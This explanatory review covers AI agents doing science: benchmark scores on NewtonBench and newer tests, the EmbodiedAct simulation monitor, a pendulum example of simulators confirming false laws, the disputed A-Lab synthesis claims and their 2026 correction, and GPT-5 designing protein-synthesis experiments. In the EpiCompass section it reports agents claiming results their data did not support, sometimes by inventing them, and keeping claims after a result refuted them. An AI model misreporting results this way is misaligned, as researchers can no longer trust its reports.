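GPT-5 found 90 per cent of the easy laws when it could see their output directly, but only 40 per cent of the hard laws in complex systems. Small measurement errors, at the lowest of four noise levels (0.0001), reduced GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 12 to 16 per cent, although the numerical fit of its equations hardly changed. Several equations can fit slightly noisy data about equally well, even though only one has the right form.

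The code tool helped weak models, which mostly needed help with arithmetic, and slightly hurt strong ones. GPT-5-mini used about 69 per cent of its code to fit functions to data, and Zheng and colleagues suspect that strong models settled too early on an equation that fitted well enough. In Gemini 2.5 Flash's written reasoning, words that suggest exploring, such as "alternatively", became rarer once it could run code. The researchers call this evidence suggestive because it is only a correlation. GPT-5's drop of 2.6 points is not much larger than the variation between runs.

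Separating exploring from deciding should help if the problem is settling too early. Mandve and Fernando (2026) tried this with two older models in *Explore, Then Commit*. A model first proposed equations while a program chose the measurements. The model then started afresh with only the data and any draft law. On medium-difficulty tasks with code, GPT-4.1-mini needed 8.6 measurements per task instead of 22.5, and its accuracy rose from 16.7 to 40.3 per cent. The new procedure also supplied automatic estimates of the exponents and limited each batch to four measurements, so the gain may not come from the separation. Choosing measurements at random worked about as well as choosing those on which the candidate equations disagreed most.

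Mandve and Fernando also found that NewtonBench's secondary score, which measures numerical error, ignores inputs for which a submitted law returns no number. One law for the bending of light gave predictions at only 770 of the 4,259 points where the true law has a value, yet its error score looked normal. The calculation also ignores signs, so a law that turned attraction into repulsion could score perfectly.

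### Newer scores and typical mistakes

The newest NewtonBench scores, from November 2026, are for smaller models. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called EpiCompass, which keeps a tree of the agent's hypotheses. After each experiment, EpiCompass checks every hypothesis against all the data so far and labels each result as supporting, conflicting or neutral. The agent then updates its confidence in each hypothesis, and it must review the whole tree before submitting an answer.

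| Model | Plain agent (%) | With POPPER-style tests (%) | With EpiCompass (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 66.5 | 66.5 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46.6 | 53.7 | 60.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 37.7 | 44.2 | 53.0 |

The best of these scores is below GPT-5's 75.9 per cent from 2025. The middle column gives the scores when the agent had to try to refute its current hypothesis before submitting it, a method adapted from POPPER. This helped two of the models and made no difference to the third.

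The researchers also classified the mistakes Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made in 243 attempts. As a plain agent, it made claims that its own data did not support in 25.1 per cent of attempts, for example by misreading or inventing a result. In 16.9 per cent it considered too narrow a range of hypotheses. In 15.7 per cent the simulator returned a result that refuted its claim, and the agent noticed the conflict but did not revise the claim. EpiCompass reduced these figures to 19.8, 14.8 and 9.5 per cent.

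Scores for the strongest recent models come from a different test. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, collected 118 problems from current research in six disciplines. For each one they took a published equation, added or changed a term, and built a simulator with constants and noise based on real data. One hidden law, for example, is a published equation for earthquake shaking with an added term for the energy that rock absorbs over distance. Agents start with no data and have a limited number of queries.

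GPT-6 earned an average mark of 72.5 out of 100 for recovering the hidden laws, compared with 58.7 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.3 for GPT-5.5. An answer that contains only the published equation gets 50, so the last two models recovered little beyond that equation on average. When asked for the published equations without seeing any data, Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced 44 per cent of them, and no other model did better.

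The same 118 problems also come in a version with real data and no hidden law. In this version, the agents had to find an equation that predicts new observations and makes scientific sense, but their equations often did only one of these. When two models' equations for a problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one was also more scientifically valid only 53.6 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. In one nuclear physics problem, a model's best-fitting equation contained a resonance peak that does not exist. While working, weaker models often wrote down equations as good as those of the leading models, but then submitted worse ones.

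### Correcting an agent while the simulation runs

In most of these tests, the agent sees a result only after the run has finished. *Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions*, by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), describes EmbodiedAct, a system that watches the simulation as it runs. It works inside MATLAB, a widely used program for engineering calculations, and has four parts:

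- A planner turns the goal into a list of requirements and steps.
- A generator writes the MATLAB commands.
- A monitor receives the simulation's output as it appears. If the numbers start to diverge, it can stop the run and have the commands corrected.
- A reviewer compares the final result with the requirements, and asks for new settings or a new plan if any are not met.

One task was to design a controller for a magnetic levitation system. The controller had to bring the system to its target within 5 seconds, overshoot by less than 20 per cent and leave no lasting error. The *gain margin*, how much stronger the feedback could get before the system became unstable, had to exceed 10 decibels. The *phase margin*, how much extra lag the system could tolerate before becoming unstable, had to exceed 45 degrees.

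EmbodiedAct first hypothesised that a simple controller, which pushes in proportion to the current error, would be enough. In simulation, the system settled slightly away from its target, which refuted the hypothesis. The planner then switched to a controller that also responds to the accumulated error and to how fast the error is changing. This was a claim revision, because the run was valid and the first design had failed it. The agent then rebuilt the simulated system as three linked blocks so that the monitor could read the values between them and locate any remaining problem. It reasoned that weaker feedback would increase the phase margin, and adjusted the settings accordingly. The final design had a phase margin of 69.7 degrees and met all five requirements. A standard textbook method, which replaces the system with a simpler approximation, had given a phase margin of 32 degrees and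 an overshoot of 35 per cent.

The final design also had an infinite gain margin, which is correct for the equations but impossible in a real device. The equations leave out the delay that every sensor and amplifier adds, and with any delay, strong enough feedback will make the system unstable.

The table gives GPT-5.2's results on 45 engineering design tasks and 107 university science problems.

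| Method | Engineering design (score out of 100) | Science problems (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning only | 48.0 | 44.9 |
| Code, with results after each run | 55.4 | 49.5 |
| EmbodiedAct | 70.6 | 54.2 |
| EmbodiedAct without the reviewer | 65.0 | 51.0 |
| EmbodiedAct without the monitor | 56.5 | 50.0 |

On the design tasks, removing the monitor reduced performance much more than removing the reviewer. But removing the monitor also disabled the corrections it triggers, so the comparison does not separate the effect of watching the run from that of the extra repairs. Running code did not always help. Claude Opus 4.5 got 56.1 per cent of the science problems right by reasoning alone, 44.9 per cent with ordinary code and 60.8 per cent with EmbodiedAct. On a set of multi-step problems, EmbodiedAct used about ten times as much text as answering directly.

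Some mistakes produced no warning. One problem asked how fast a clown must throw balls to juggle four of them with a 0.9-second cycle. The agent assumed that each ball stays in the air for four cycles, and calculated 17.7 metres per second. The program ran without errors. The reviewer, a language model, flagged the answer as suspicious. On the second attempt, the agent saw that a ball is in the air for only three cycles, which gives 13.2 metres per second. The correction came from rethinking the problem rather than from the simulation's output.

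A second attempt did not help with another problem, about air pressure at an altitude of 11 kilometres. Both attempts assumed that air temperature is the same at every height and gave 0.27 atmospheres, while the benchmark's answer is 0.72. The standard model of the atmosphere, which includes the cooling of air with height, gives about 0.22 atmospheres, so the answer marked wrong was much closer to reality than the benchmark's. Zhang and colleagues warn that success in a simulation is not physical validation, and that an agent may find designs that work only because of a simulator's imperfections.

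### A pendulum that always keeps the same time

A simple example shows how a simulator can confirm a false claim every time. Suppose an agent claims that the period of a pendulum, the time it takes to swing out and back, does not depend on how far it swings. For a small weight on a light rod of length L, with no friction, the angle θ from the vertical obeys

θ″ = −(g/L) sin θ

where θ″ is the angular acceleration and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For small angles in radians, sin θ is almost equal to θ, so textbooks often use the simpler equation

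θ″ = −(g/L) θ

The simpler equation gives the same period, T₀ = 2π√(L/g), for every starting angle. For a one-metre pendulum this is 2.006 seconds. If the programmer used this equation, the agent will measure 2.006 seconds whether it starts the pendulum at 10, 45 or 90 degrees.

The full equation gives a longer period for wide swings. At 90 degrees, sin θ is 1 but θ is 1.571, so the simpler equation pulls the pendulum back 57 per cent too hard. The exact period for a starting angle θ₀ is

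T = T₀ / M(1, cos(θ₀/2))

Here M is the *arithmetic–geometric mean*, the value two numbers approach when they are repeatedly replaced with their average and the square root of their product. For 90 degrees, the numbers 1 and 0.7071 become 0.8536 and 0.8409, then both become 0.8472. Dividing 1 by 0.8472 gives 1.180, so the true period is 18 per cent longer.

| Starting angle | Simulator (seconds) | Full equation (seconds) | Difference |
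|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 2.006 | 2.010 | 0.2% |
| 45° | 2.006 | 2.086 | 4.0% |
| 90° | 2.006 | 2.368 | 18.0% |

The simulator would return 2.006 seconds whether or not the period of a real pendulum depends on how far it swings. The likelihood ratio for the claim about real pendulums is therefore exactly 1, and more runs would not change that. The runs do support the claim that the period is constant in this simulator. An agent could wrongly conclude that the period of a real pendulum is constant too, without making any mistake in its code, statistics or reading of the output.

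### Checks on a simulator

Engineers distinguish between *verification*, which is checking whether a program solves its equations correctly, and *validation*, which is checking whether those equations describe the real system well enough for the purpose. The small-angle pendulum can pass all four common checks if they are done carelessly.

To test convergence, the user shrinks the time step and checks whether the answer settles. With the simple stepping formula from the start of this section and a step of 0.01 seconds, the energy of the simulated pendulum grows by about 22 per cent in each swing. Halving the step reduces this to about 10 per cent, so the growth is a numerical error. With small enough steps, the period settles at 2.006 seconds. This confirms that the program solves the small-angle equation, but that equation is wrong for wide swings.

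Checking whether energy is conserved can expose a fault in a simulator, but only if the energy formula comes from physics and not from the simulator's own equation. Without friction, a pendulum's energy should stay constant. In a simulator that uses the small-angle equation, potential energy is proportional to θ², and an accurate solution keeps the total energy calculated this way constant. The potential energy of a real pendulum is proportional to 1 − cos θ. Judged by that formula, a simulated pendulum released at 90 degrees reaches the bottom with 23 per cent more kinetic energy than it could have gained by falling.

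Two independently written programs are unlikely to contain the same bug. But if both programmers copied the small-angle pendulum equation from a textbook, both programs will give a period of 2.006 seconds. A second program tests the choice of equation only if its author made that choice separately. An AI agent that writes both programs may make the same simplification twice.

**Comparison with measurements.** A real one-metre pendulum released at 90 degrees takes about 0.36 seconds longer per swing than the simulator predicts, or 11 frames of video at 30 frames per second. At 10 degrees the difference is only 0.004 seconds, so the simulator would appear correct. A successful comparison therefore supports the simulator only near the conditions measured. AI systems often use simulators to explore unmeasured conditions, as when a materials laboratory chooses compounds by their computed stability.

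The agents in the diamond study made a comparison of this kind, and the contrast they predicted was within 1 per cent of the measured one. Their prediction came from a formula rather than a step-by-step simulation, but it still depended on whether the model described the real diamond. The agents' simulated copy of the experiment could not have tested this, because a simulated diamond follows whatever spin model its programmer gives it. A simulator would also have left out someone switching on the room lights, unless a programmer had included it.

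## A robotic materials laboratory and its correction: A-Lab

A laboratory experiment can reveal behaviour that a simulator's equations leave out, but instruments record only some properties of a sample, and somebody has to interpret the readings. At A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, software interpreted them. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) reported that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days, a success rate of 71 per cent. Other chemists disputed the result within days, and the journal published a correction in January 2026.

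### From a computed structure to a powder

The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of computed crystal structures. In such a database, a compound counts as stable if no mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition has a lower energy. Szymanski and colleagues chose compounds that were stable or nearly stable by this measure, would not react with air, and were missing from the main database of experimentally known structures.

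A-Lab then ran a closed loop for each target:

1. A model trained on 33,343 published procedures finds similar known materials and proposes up to five recipes. A second model proposes a temperature.
2. Robots weigh and mix the powders, then heat them in a furnace for four hours.
3. A robot grinds the product, and an X-ray instrument scans it for eight minutes.
4. One program identifies the compounds in the sample, and another estimates how much of each it contains.
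5. If the target makes up more than half of the sample, A-Lab stops. Otherwise, an algorithm called ARROWS3 proposes another recipe, until none are left to try.

In their supplementary notes, Szymanski and colleagues describe how the ARROWS3 algorithm revised a recipe for CaFe₂P₂O₉, a calcium iron phosphate. The first four recipes, at 1,100 °C, gave glassy samples that had probably melted. At 800 °C, all four gave the same two simpler phosphates. ARROWS3 calculated that turning these into the target would release only 8 millielectronvolts of energy per atom, too little to drive the reaction well, so it proposed two new ingredient combinations. One produced the same two phosphates again. The other formed a different intermediate compound at 900 °C, which could release 77 millielectronvolts per atom by reacting with calcium oxide. At 1,000 °C, this recipe gave a sample that was 75 per cent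 target.

The failed runs were valid tests of their recipes, so A-Lab was right to drop those recipes. The failures were only weak evidence that the compound can't be made, because an untried recipe might still work.

The 17 targets that A-Lab failed to make were harder to interpret. Szymanski and colleagues blamed slow reactions for 11 of them, and made two of those 11 themselves by using a hotter furnace or by regrinding and reheating the powder. Every attempt at another target, La₅Mn₅O₁₆, produced LaMnO₃ instead. Chemists have often made LaMnO₃, but it is highly unstable according to the database's calculations, so the fault probably lay in the calculations rather than the recipes.

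### How a diffraction pattern identifies a compound

The atoms in a crystal lie in evenly spaced layers. X-rays that reflect from one layer travel slightly further than those that reflect from the layer above it. When the extra distance is a whole number of wavelengths, the reflections reinforce one another and the detector records a peak. This happens when

nλ = 2d sin θ

where λ is the wavelength, d the distance between layers, θ the angle between the beam and the layers, and n a whole number. Charts usually show the angle 2θ. With X-rays of 1.54 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), layers 4.20 ångströms apart give their first peak at 21.1 degrees.

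A powder contains tiny crystals in every orientation, so one scan records peaks from many sets of layers. The positions of the peaks show the size and shape of the crystal's repeating unit. Their heights depend on which atoms are in which positions, because atoms with more electrons scatter X-rays more strongly. In a scan of a mixture, the patterns of all its compounds overlap.

To test a proposed structure, chemists use *Rietveld refinement*. They calculate the pattern the structure would give, then adjust details such as the layer spacing until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. A close match does not prove the structure is right, since a different one may match just as well.

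A-Lab automated this step with a reinforcement learning agent rewarded for reducing the mismatch. The agent trained on eight patterns, all from samples of one compound, Li₂MnO₃. It then estimated the proportions in mixtures of two other simple compounds reasonably accurately. Many of A-Lab's targets were much more complicated, and one contained six elements.

### Ordered and disordered crystals

In an *ordered* crystal, each element has its own positions, while in a *disordered* one, two or more elements share the same positions at random. The Materials Project describes every compound as ordered, because its calculations cannot place three quarters of a magnesium atom and a quarter of a nickel atom at one position.

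Mg₃NiO₄ was one of the two targets the researchers made by hand. Its metal atoms sit at the corners and face centres of a cube 4.20 ångströms wide. In the ordered version, nickel takes the corners and magnesium the face centres, so layers containing both metals alternate with layers containing only magnesium, 2.10 ångströms apart. At 21.1 degrees, X-rays from neighbouring layers are exactly half a wavelength out of step. They cancel only partly, because nickel has 28 electrons and magnesium 12, so the mixed layers scatter more strongly and a peak remains. In the disordered version, all the layers have the same average composition, so the X-rays cancel and the peak disappears.

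The measured pattern had no peak at 21.1 degrees. Leeman, Liu and colleagues concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) that the sample was a disordered mixture of magnesium and nickel oxides, a kind of material chemists had studied for years. The spacing of its layers matched a ratio of three magnesium atoms to one nickel atom, so the sample apparently had the predicted composition but not the predicted order.

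Diffraction can't always distinguish an ordered compound from a disordered one. The height of an ordering peak depends on the square of the difference in scattering between the two elements. Tin has 50 electrons and antimony 51, so in the same arrangement their ordering peak would be roughly 250 times weaker than that of nickel and magnesium. For the target Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, the ordered and disordered versions have almost identical patterns. A good fit to the ordered version is therefore almost no evidence that the sample is ordered (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

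### The critique

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, raised objections on social media within days of publication. He and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then worked on the fuller analysis by Leeman and colleagues. The team examined 36 samples, including the two made by hand, in which the target reportedly made up more than half of the product. They found at least one of four faults in 35 of them.

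| Fault | Samples | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one very poorly | 18 | Ba₂ZrSnO₆, where starting materials and known compounds fit better |
| The structure used for the fit differs from the predicted one | 8 | Mg₃NiO₄, predicted as ordered but fitted as disordered |
| Nothing shows the predicted order, and a disordered version is already known | 24 | Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, a relative of the ancient pigment Naples Yellow |
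| The compound is correctly identified but already reported | 3 | MnAgO₂ |

Leeman and colleagues accepted that A-Lab had made three of its 58 targets (5 per cent). Other researchers had already reported all three between 2021 and 2023, so the critics counted none of them as new. Only CaFe₂P₂O₉, the compound whose recipe A-Lab had revised, had convincing diffraction data.

Their central objection was that A-Lab had looked only for confirmation. To show that a sample contains a new compound, a chemist must show that known compounds, including leftover ingredients, explain the pattern less well. A chemist cannot judge this from the mismatch score alone. A missing ordering peak may refute the predicted structure even if it hardly changes the score, while a missing impurity peak of the same size may not matter.

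The critique has limits too. Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from published images, and they did not refit every sample or claim that their fits were definitive. For many targets, they showed only that evidence for an ordered compound was missing, not that the compound was absent. But the dispute did not have to become a case of the experimenters' regress, because both sides could fit rival structures to the same patterns.

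Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project with Yan Zeng, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023. He offered new evidence that the samples contained the right elements, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*. He conceded that a human could do "a higher-quality refinement" of the data, and said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve (Chemistry World, 2024). This is a fair defence of the engineering, but the paper had also claimed that the compounds existed and were new. The team also replied that the compounds were "new to the A-lab", which Leeman and colleagues said made the paper's title and abstract highly misleading.

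### The 2026 correction

The *Author Correction* (2026) appeared on 19 January. Szymanski and colleagues had refined the diffraction patterns again by hand, and reviewers had checked the new analysis. The team removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had been in the training data by mistake. Of the 40 remaining successes, they confirmed 36 and judged the other four inconclusive from diffraction alone. They also explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

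| | 2023 report | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Made by A-Lab | 41 (71%) | 36 (63%) |
| Inconclusive | None | 4 |
| Recipes that produced the target | 37% of 355 | 30% of 353 |

The 36 confirmed compounds are a different group from the 36 samples in the critique. The critique included two samples that people had made and left out those with a low yield.

The corrected article, now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, answers several of the objections. The researchers checked whether any known compound could explain each pattern as well as the target could, a comparison that Leeman and colleagues had found missing. They report that only fits including the target were satisfactory in the 36 confirmed cases. They also warn that many samples contained prominent by-products. In the first version, they wrote that 52 of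 the 58 targets had no previous synthesis reports, to the best of their knowledge. They now acknowledge earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of them.

The objection about order remains. The corrected article counts a target as made if the sample contains either an ordered or a partly disordered version of it, so a known disordered compound with the target's composition and basic structure now counts as a success rather than a rival explanation. This rule is reasonable for the claim that A-Lab can make a material of a given composition. But meeting the rule does not help to show that A-Lab made the ordered structure in the database, and Leeman and colleagues point out that disorder can change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties.

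The correction also leaves the calculations largely untested. Szymanski and colleagues still argue that the high success rate shows computed stability can identify compounds that can be made. But the calculations describe ordered crystals, so a disordered product does not directly confirm them. The experiment also included no compounds predicted to be clearly unstable as a negative control. Among the 57 targets, all stable or nearly so, computed stability showed no clear relationship with success.

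The same problem occurs outside A-Lab. *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* (2026) argues that computational tools still often mistake known disordered compounds for new ordered ones. Its main example is MatterGen, a Microsoft system that proposes new materials.

### Commanded, realised and observed conditions

*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, a review by Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), distinguishes three kinds of conditions that are easily confused in a laboratory record. *Commanded conditions* are what the system told the equipment to do, *realised conditions* are what happened to the sample, and *observed conditions* are what the instruments recorded. Three of A-Lab's targets show how these can differ.

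| Target | Commanded | Realised | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaCr₂P₂O₉ | Two phosphorus atoms for every three metal atoms | Some of the phosphate evaporated in the furnace | A separate test found 0.37 phosphorus atoms per metal atom instead of 0.66 |
| Mg₃NiO₄ | Three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom | Probably the right composition, with the metals disordered | No peak at 21.1 degrees |
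| MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄ | Ingredients for a compound with ordered magnesium and copper | Unknown | The scan began at 10 degrees, but the peak that would show order is at 9.3 |

The furnace can run exactly as programmed and still produce the wrong mixture, as it did with CaCr₂P₂O₉. Such a failed run is weak evidence about the compound's stability, because the sample no longer had the right ingredients. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, even a perfect fit to the recorded data could not have confirmed the order, because of the missing observation.

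### Three ways to close the loop

Xu and colleagues also distinguish three kinds of *closure*, each of which can fail separately.

*Operational closure* means that the experiment carried out is the one intended. A-Lab did well mechanically. Over 18 months and 2,455 samples, its equipment needed human help in about 3.9 per cent of tasks on average, and broken crucibles destroyed about 0.5 per cent of samples. These figures cover faults such as a dropped object or a lost connection, but they would not include evaporating phosphate, because it stops neither the robots nor the furnace.

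*Epistemic closure* means that a result changes a belief or the choice of the next experiment. A-Lab achieved this in its search for a recipe for CaFe₂P₂O₉. Its algorithm found better recipes for nine targets in all, including six for which the first recipes had produced none of the target material.

*Evidential closure*, meaning that the record supports the claim, was A-Lab's main weakness. The robots made real powders and the instrument measured real patterns, but software identified the compounds from those patterns. The instrument and the software together formed the evaluator, so a flaw in either could produce a false success. A false success also affects later experiments, because A-Lab stops looking for better recipes once the software reports that more than half of the sample is the target.

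Xu and colleagues warn that a single score can hide which of the three has failed. A-Lab's score was the estimated yield. The yield falls both when phosphate evaporates and when the ingredients are poorly chosen, but the first problem requires changing the heating or the form of the ingredients, and the second requires a different reaction. Misidentifying a compound can raise the estimated yield, so a system designed only to increase it would not check for this mistake.

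A laboratory can reduce this risk by deciding before each run which observation would distinguish the target from its closest known alternative. The agents in the diamond study did this when they rejected a design that could not distinguish their law from interpolation. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, this would have required a scan starting below 9.3 degrees. For CaNi(PO₃)₄, another target, the predicted X-ray pattern is almost identical to that of a known nickel phosphate with no calcium, so the laboratory would have needed to measure the crystals' calcium content or use a different technique, such as neutron diffraction.

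## GPT-5 and an automated protein-synthesis laboratory

In February 2026, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, reported an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-5 designed reactions for robots at Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston biotechnology company. The reactions made a fluorescent protein, which is much simpler to measure than A-Lab's powders, whose compounds software had to identify. The best recipe made the protein for 40 per cent less than the best published one. It is harder to tell how much of the saving came from GPT-5's designs, because people were improving the laboratory at the same time.

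### Cell-free protein synthesis and its cost

Living cells make a protein by copying its gene into RNA and using the RNA as a guide to join amino acids. *Cell-free protein synthesis* does the same in a drop of liquid. Technicians grow *E. coli* bacteria, break them open and keep the *lysate*, the fluid that contains the cells' protein-making machinery. They add DNA that encodes the protein they want, along with amino acids, RNA building blocks, an energy source, salts and a buffer to keep the acidity steady. These ingredients interact, so the best amount of one depends on the amounts of the others.

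The test protein was superfolder green fluorescent protein (sfGFP), an engineered jellyfish protein. An instrument shines blue light on each reaction and measures the green light that comes back. Samples of known concentration then allow software to convert the reading into a yield in grams per litre. GPT-5's objective was to minimise

cost per gram = cost of a litre of reaction mixture / grams of protein per litre

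The benchmark recipe was RFopt, from the laboratory of the bioengineer Michael Jewett. Olsen, Copeland and colleagues found it by testing 1,231 formulations (*Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations*, 2026). They focused on the reagents, meaning everything except the lysate and DNA, and cut the reagent cost to $60 per gram of protein. Lysate and DNA then made up more than 90 per cent of RFopt's total cost of $698 per gram, so Smith and colleagues aimed to reduce the total cost.

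### Checking a design before the robots run it

Coscientist wrote its own robot code, but GPT-5 only filled in a structured file describing a plate with 384 small wells. A schema written with Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, tested each file at three levels:

- For the whole plate, it checked the layout, the columns reserved for calibration samples, and the number and position of the controls.
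- For each reaction, it checked that the design included the required number of replicates.
- For each list of reagents, it checked that they were in stock and that their volumes were within the permitted range.

Each reaction had a volume of 20 microlitres. Ginkgo's dispensers added 2 microlitres of buffer, 2 of DNA solution and 5 of lysate, and GPT-5 chose the contents of the remaining 11. A full plate held 78 compositions in four wells each, along with positive and negative controls and purified sfGFP for calibration.

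Some designs failed the check, so the researchers had GPT-5 generate twice as many as they needed. Ginkgo's software converted the accepted designs into runs of robot protocols. Ginkgo's staff had written these protocols, because the researchers wanted GPT-5 to explore reaction mixtures instead of debugging robot instructions. The robots filled the plates, incubated them and measured the fluorescence, and software returned the yields to GPT-5 for the next round of designs.

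The schema could not guarantee that every plate received the same treatment. The reactions were supposed to incubate for 20 hours, but this sometimes stretched to 30 when the laboratory was busy, and some plates got six hours with shaking. The actual conditions therefore differed from the specified ones, as at A-Lab, and the same composition could give different yields on different plates. Only from Step 3 onwards was GPT-5 told how long the plates had actually incubated.

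### Two flawed plates

Smith and colleagues found fundamental design flaws in two of the 480 plates that GPT-5 designed for the six steps. In one, GPT-5 tried to use less than the required 2 microlitres of buffer to make room for more of the other reagents. The total in its file stayed within 20 microlitres, but the reactions exceeded that volume, presumably because the dispenser added the full amount of buffer anyway. For example, if a 20-microlitre design listed 0.5 microlitres of buffer, the well would hold 21.5 microlitres, and every other ingredient would be about 7 per cent more dilute than recorded. The researchers tightened the schema to prevent a repeat.

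Joy Jiao, who leads OpenAI's life sciences research, was probably describing the same plate in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. She said that GPT-5 added so many new reagents that it set the amount of water to a negative number, and that Ginkgo's technicians noticed the problem and ran the experiment anyway at a slightly larger volume. According to the paper, however, the team discovered both flaws after the plates had run.

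The other flaw came from a bug in code GPT-5 had written to convert nanolitres to microlitres. The code divided by a million instead of a thousand, so the volumes came out 1,000 times too small. Of the reagents GPT-5 had chosen, only glucose and ribose ended up in the wells. Without the building blocks of RNA, the reactions made no protein.

This plate was not a valid run of the experiment GPT-5 had planned, so its zero yields are not evidence against the intended compositions. Recording the zeros as results for those compositions might have led GPT-5 to avoid good recipes in later rounds. A stricter schema could reject any mixture without ready-made RNA building blocks, but it would also block some useful experiments, because GPT-5 was partly looking for cheaper substitutes for those building blocks.

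Smith and colleagues conclude that hallucinations were rare, occurring in less than 1 per cent of the executed designs. This figure covers only designs that had passed the schema check, so it does not measure how often GPT-5 produced a faulty design.

### Six steps

The table shows how the experiment progressed. "Cost" here means the cost of a litre of reaction mixture.

| Step | Plates | Compositions | What was new | Result |
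|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | No earlier data or example reactions | Some protein, with very noisy measurements at first |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from Step 0 | Lower cost, similar yield |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Some reagents that GPT-5 had suggested | Lower cost, higher yield |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | New DNA template and lysate, computer tools, more data, the RFopt paper | A jump in performance on both measures |
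| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Much the same approach as Step 3 | Lower cost, higher yield |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | A rubric for choosing designs | Similar cost, much higher yield |

The counts for the six steps add up to 480 plates and 28,008 compositions, although the paper gives a total of 29,527 compositions for the same steps. It also reports more than 580 plates and 36,000 compositions over six months, which must include work outside the six steps. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) attributes these larger totals to the six rounds. Scientific American says all 36,000 tests took two months, but Steps 3 to 5 alone took that long.

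In its notebook entries for Step 0, GPT-5 criticised the variation between replicates. On some plates the standard deviation was more than 40 per cent of the average. Ginkgo's staff responded by diluting three reagent stocks so that the dispenser could measure them more accurately, and changing others to stop ingredients from settling out of solution. For example, they switched to a maltodextrin (a starch-like sugar) with shorter chains. These changes reduced the median variation to 17 per cent.

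With four replicates, the average yield of a composition had an error of about 20 per cent before the repair and 8.5 per cent afterwards. Even with the smaller error, if all 7,809 compositions in Step 5 had been equally good, the top one would have looked about 30 per cent better than average by luck. The researchers therefore retested promising compositions in larger containers, and the published cost of $422 per gram comes from those tests.

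### What the data supported

At the end, the researchers asked GPT-5 to summarise what it had learned from Steps 3 to 5, guided its summary, and checked the median yields themselves.

| Change to the mixture | Result |
|---|---|
| More HEPES, a cheap buffer | Median yield of 0.177 g/L with the larger additions, 0.057 with none (Step 4) |
| A moderate amount of phosphate | Strong yields at 5–10 millimoles per litre, almost none above 25 (Step 5) |
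| Spermidine, which may stabilise RNA | 0.253 g/L with it, 0.131 without (Step 5) |
| Adenosine in place of some AMP, an RNA building block | 0.279 g/L with it, 0.138 without (Step 5) |
| Cheaper relatives of two other building blocks, CMP and UMP | Attempts to replace them failed |
| Sodium hexametaphosphate | No benefit |

The failed substitutions show that GPT-5 could drop an idea that did not work. The positive results are weaker evidence of what caused them, because the reactions with spermidine may have differed from the others in their buffer or adenosine too. The recipe with the lowest cost per gram contains neither spermidine nor adenosine. Olsen and colleagues had found that adding HEPES or spermidine alone to a simpler mixture did not raise the yield, though either might still help in combination with other ingredients. A direct test would compare pairs of wells that differ only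 in spermidine. Smith and colleagues call GPT-5's explanations plausible but say that testing them requires further experiments.

GPT-5 also made some good suggestions before it saw the RFopt paper. It identified nucleoside triphosphates, the ready-to-use building blocks of RNA, as a major cost and proposed cheaper monophosphates, potassium phosphate and ribose. All three are in RFopt. The suggestion to use monophosphates may have come from GPT-5's training data, however, since three of the nine earlier formulations that Olsen and colleagues tested already used them.

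GPT-5 put polyphosphate at the top of its list of new reagents, together with an enzyme that uses it to recharge the building blocks. Staff could not buy most of the enzymes GPT-5 suggested, so the poor result for sodium hexametaphosphate, a type of polyphosphate, does not rule out the combination.

### Critique scores from another model

GPT-5 produced more valid designs than the laboratory could run, so the researchers had to choose among them. In Steps 0 to 2, another language model, instructed to act as a principal investigator, criticised and scored each design. In Steps 3 and 4, the researchers chose at random from the designs that passed the schema. In Step 5, they graded GPT-5's reasoning against a rubric, written by experts, that rewarded thorough analysis and varied mixtures.

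Smith and colleagues did not establish a link between the critique scores and better designs. Some of the best compositions came from designs with low scores, and costs kept falling after the scoring stopped. This fits the earlier finding by Si and colleagues that reviewers' scores for research ideas were mostly poor predictors of the scores given after the ideas were carried out.

The experiment did not test the critic well, though. The laboratory favoured high-scoring designs, so it had less data on low-scoring ones. The improvement without scoring also coincided with new lysate, DNA and tools. A fairer test would run designs across the full range of scores with the same materials, then compare the scores with the yields.

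### What produced the saving

Between Steps 2 and 3, Ginkgo's staff switched to a different DNA template and improved how they prepared the lysate. GPT-5 also gained internet access, a computer with data-analysis software, much more detailed experimental data and the RFopt paper. Smith and colleagues credit the jump in performance to all these changes together. OpenAI's announcement mentions the computer, browser and papers but not the new lysate or DNA. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* points out that the gains are hard to attribute precisely because the changes were made together. Running the best recipe from Step 2 with the new lysate and DNA would have shown how much the materials contributed.

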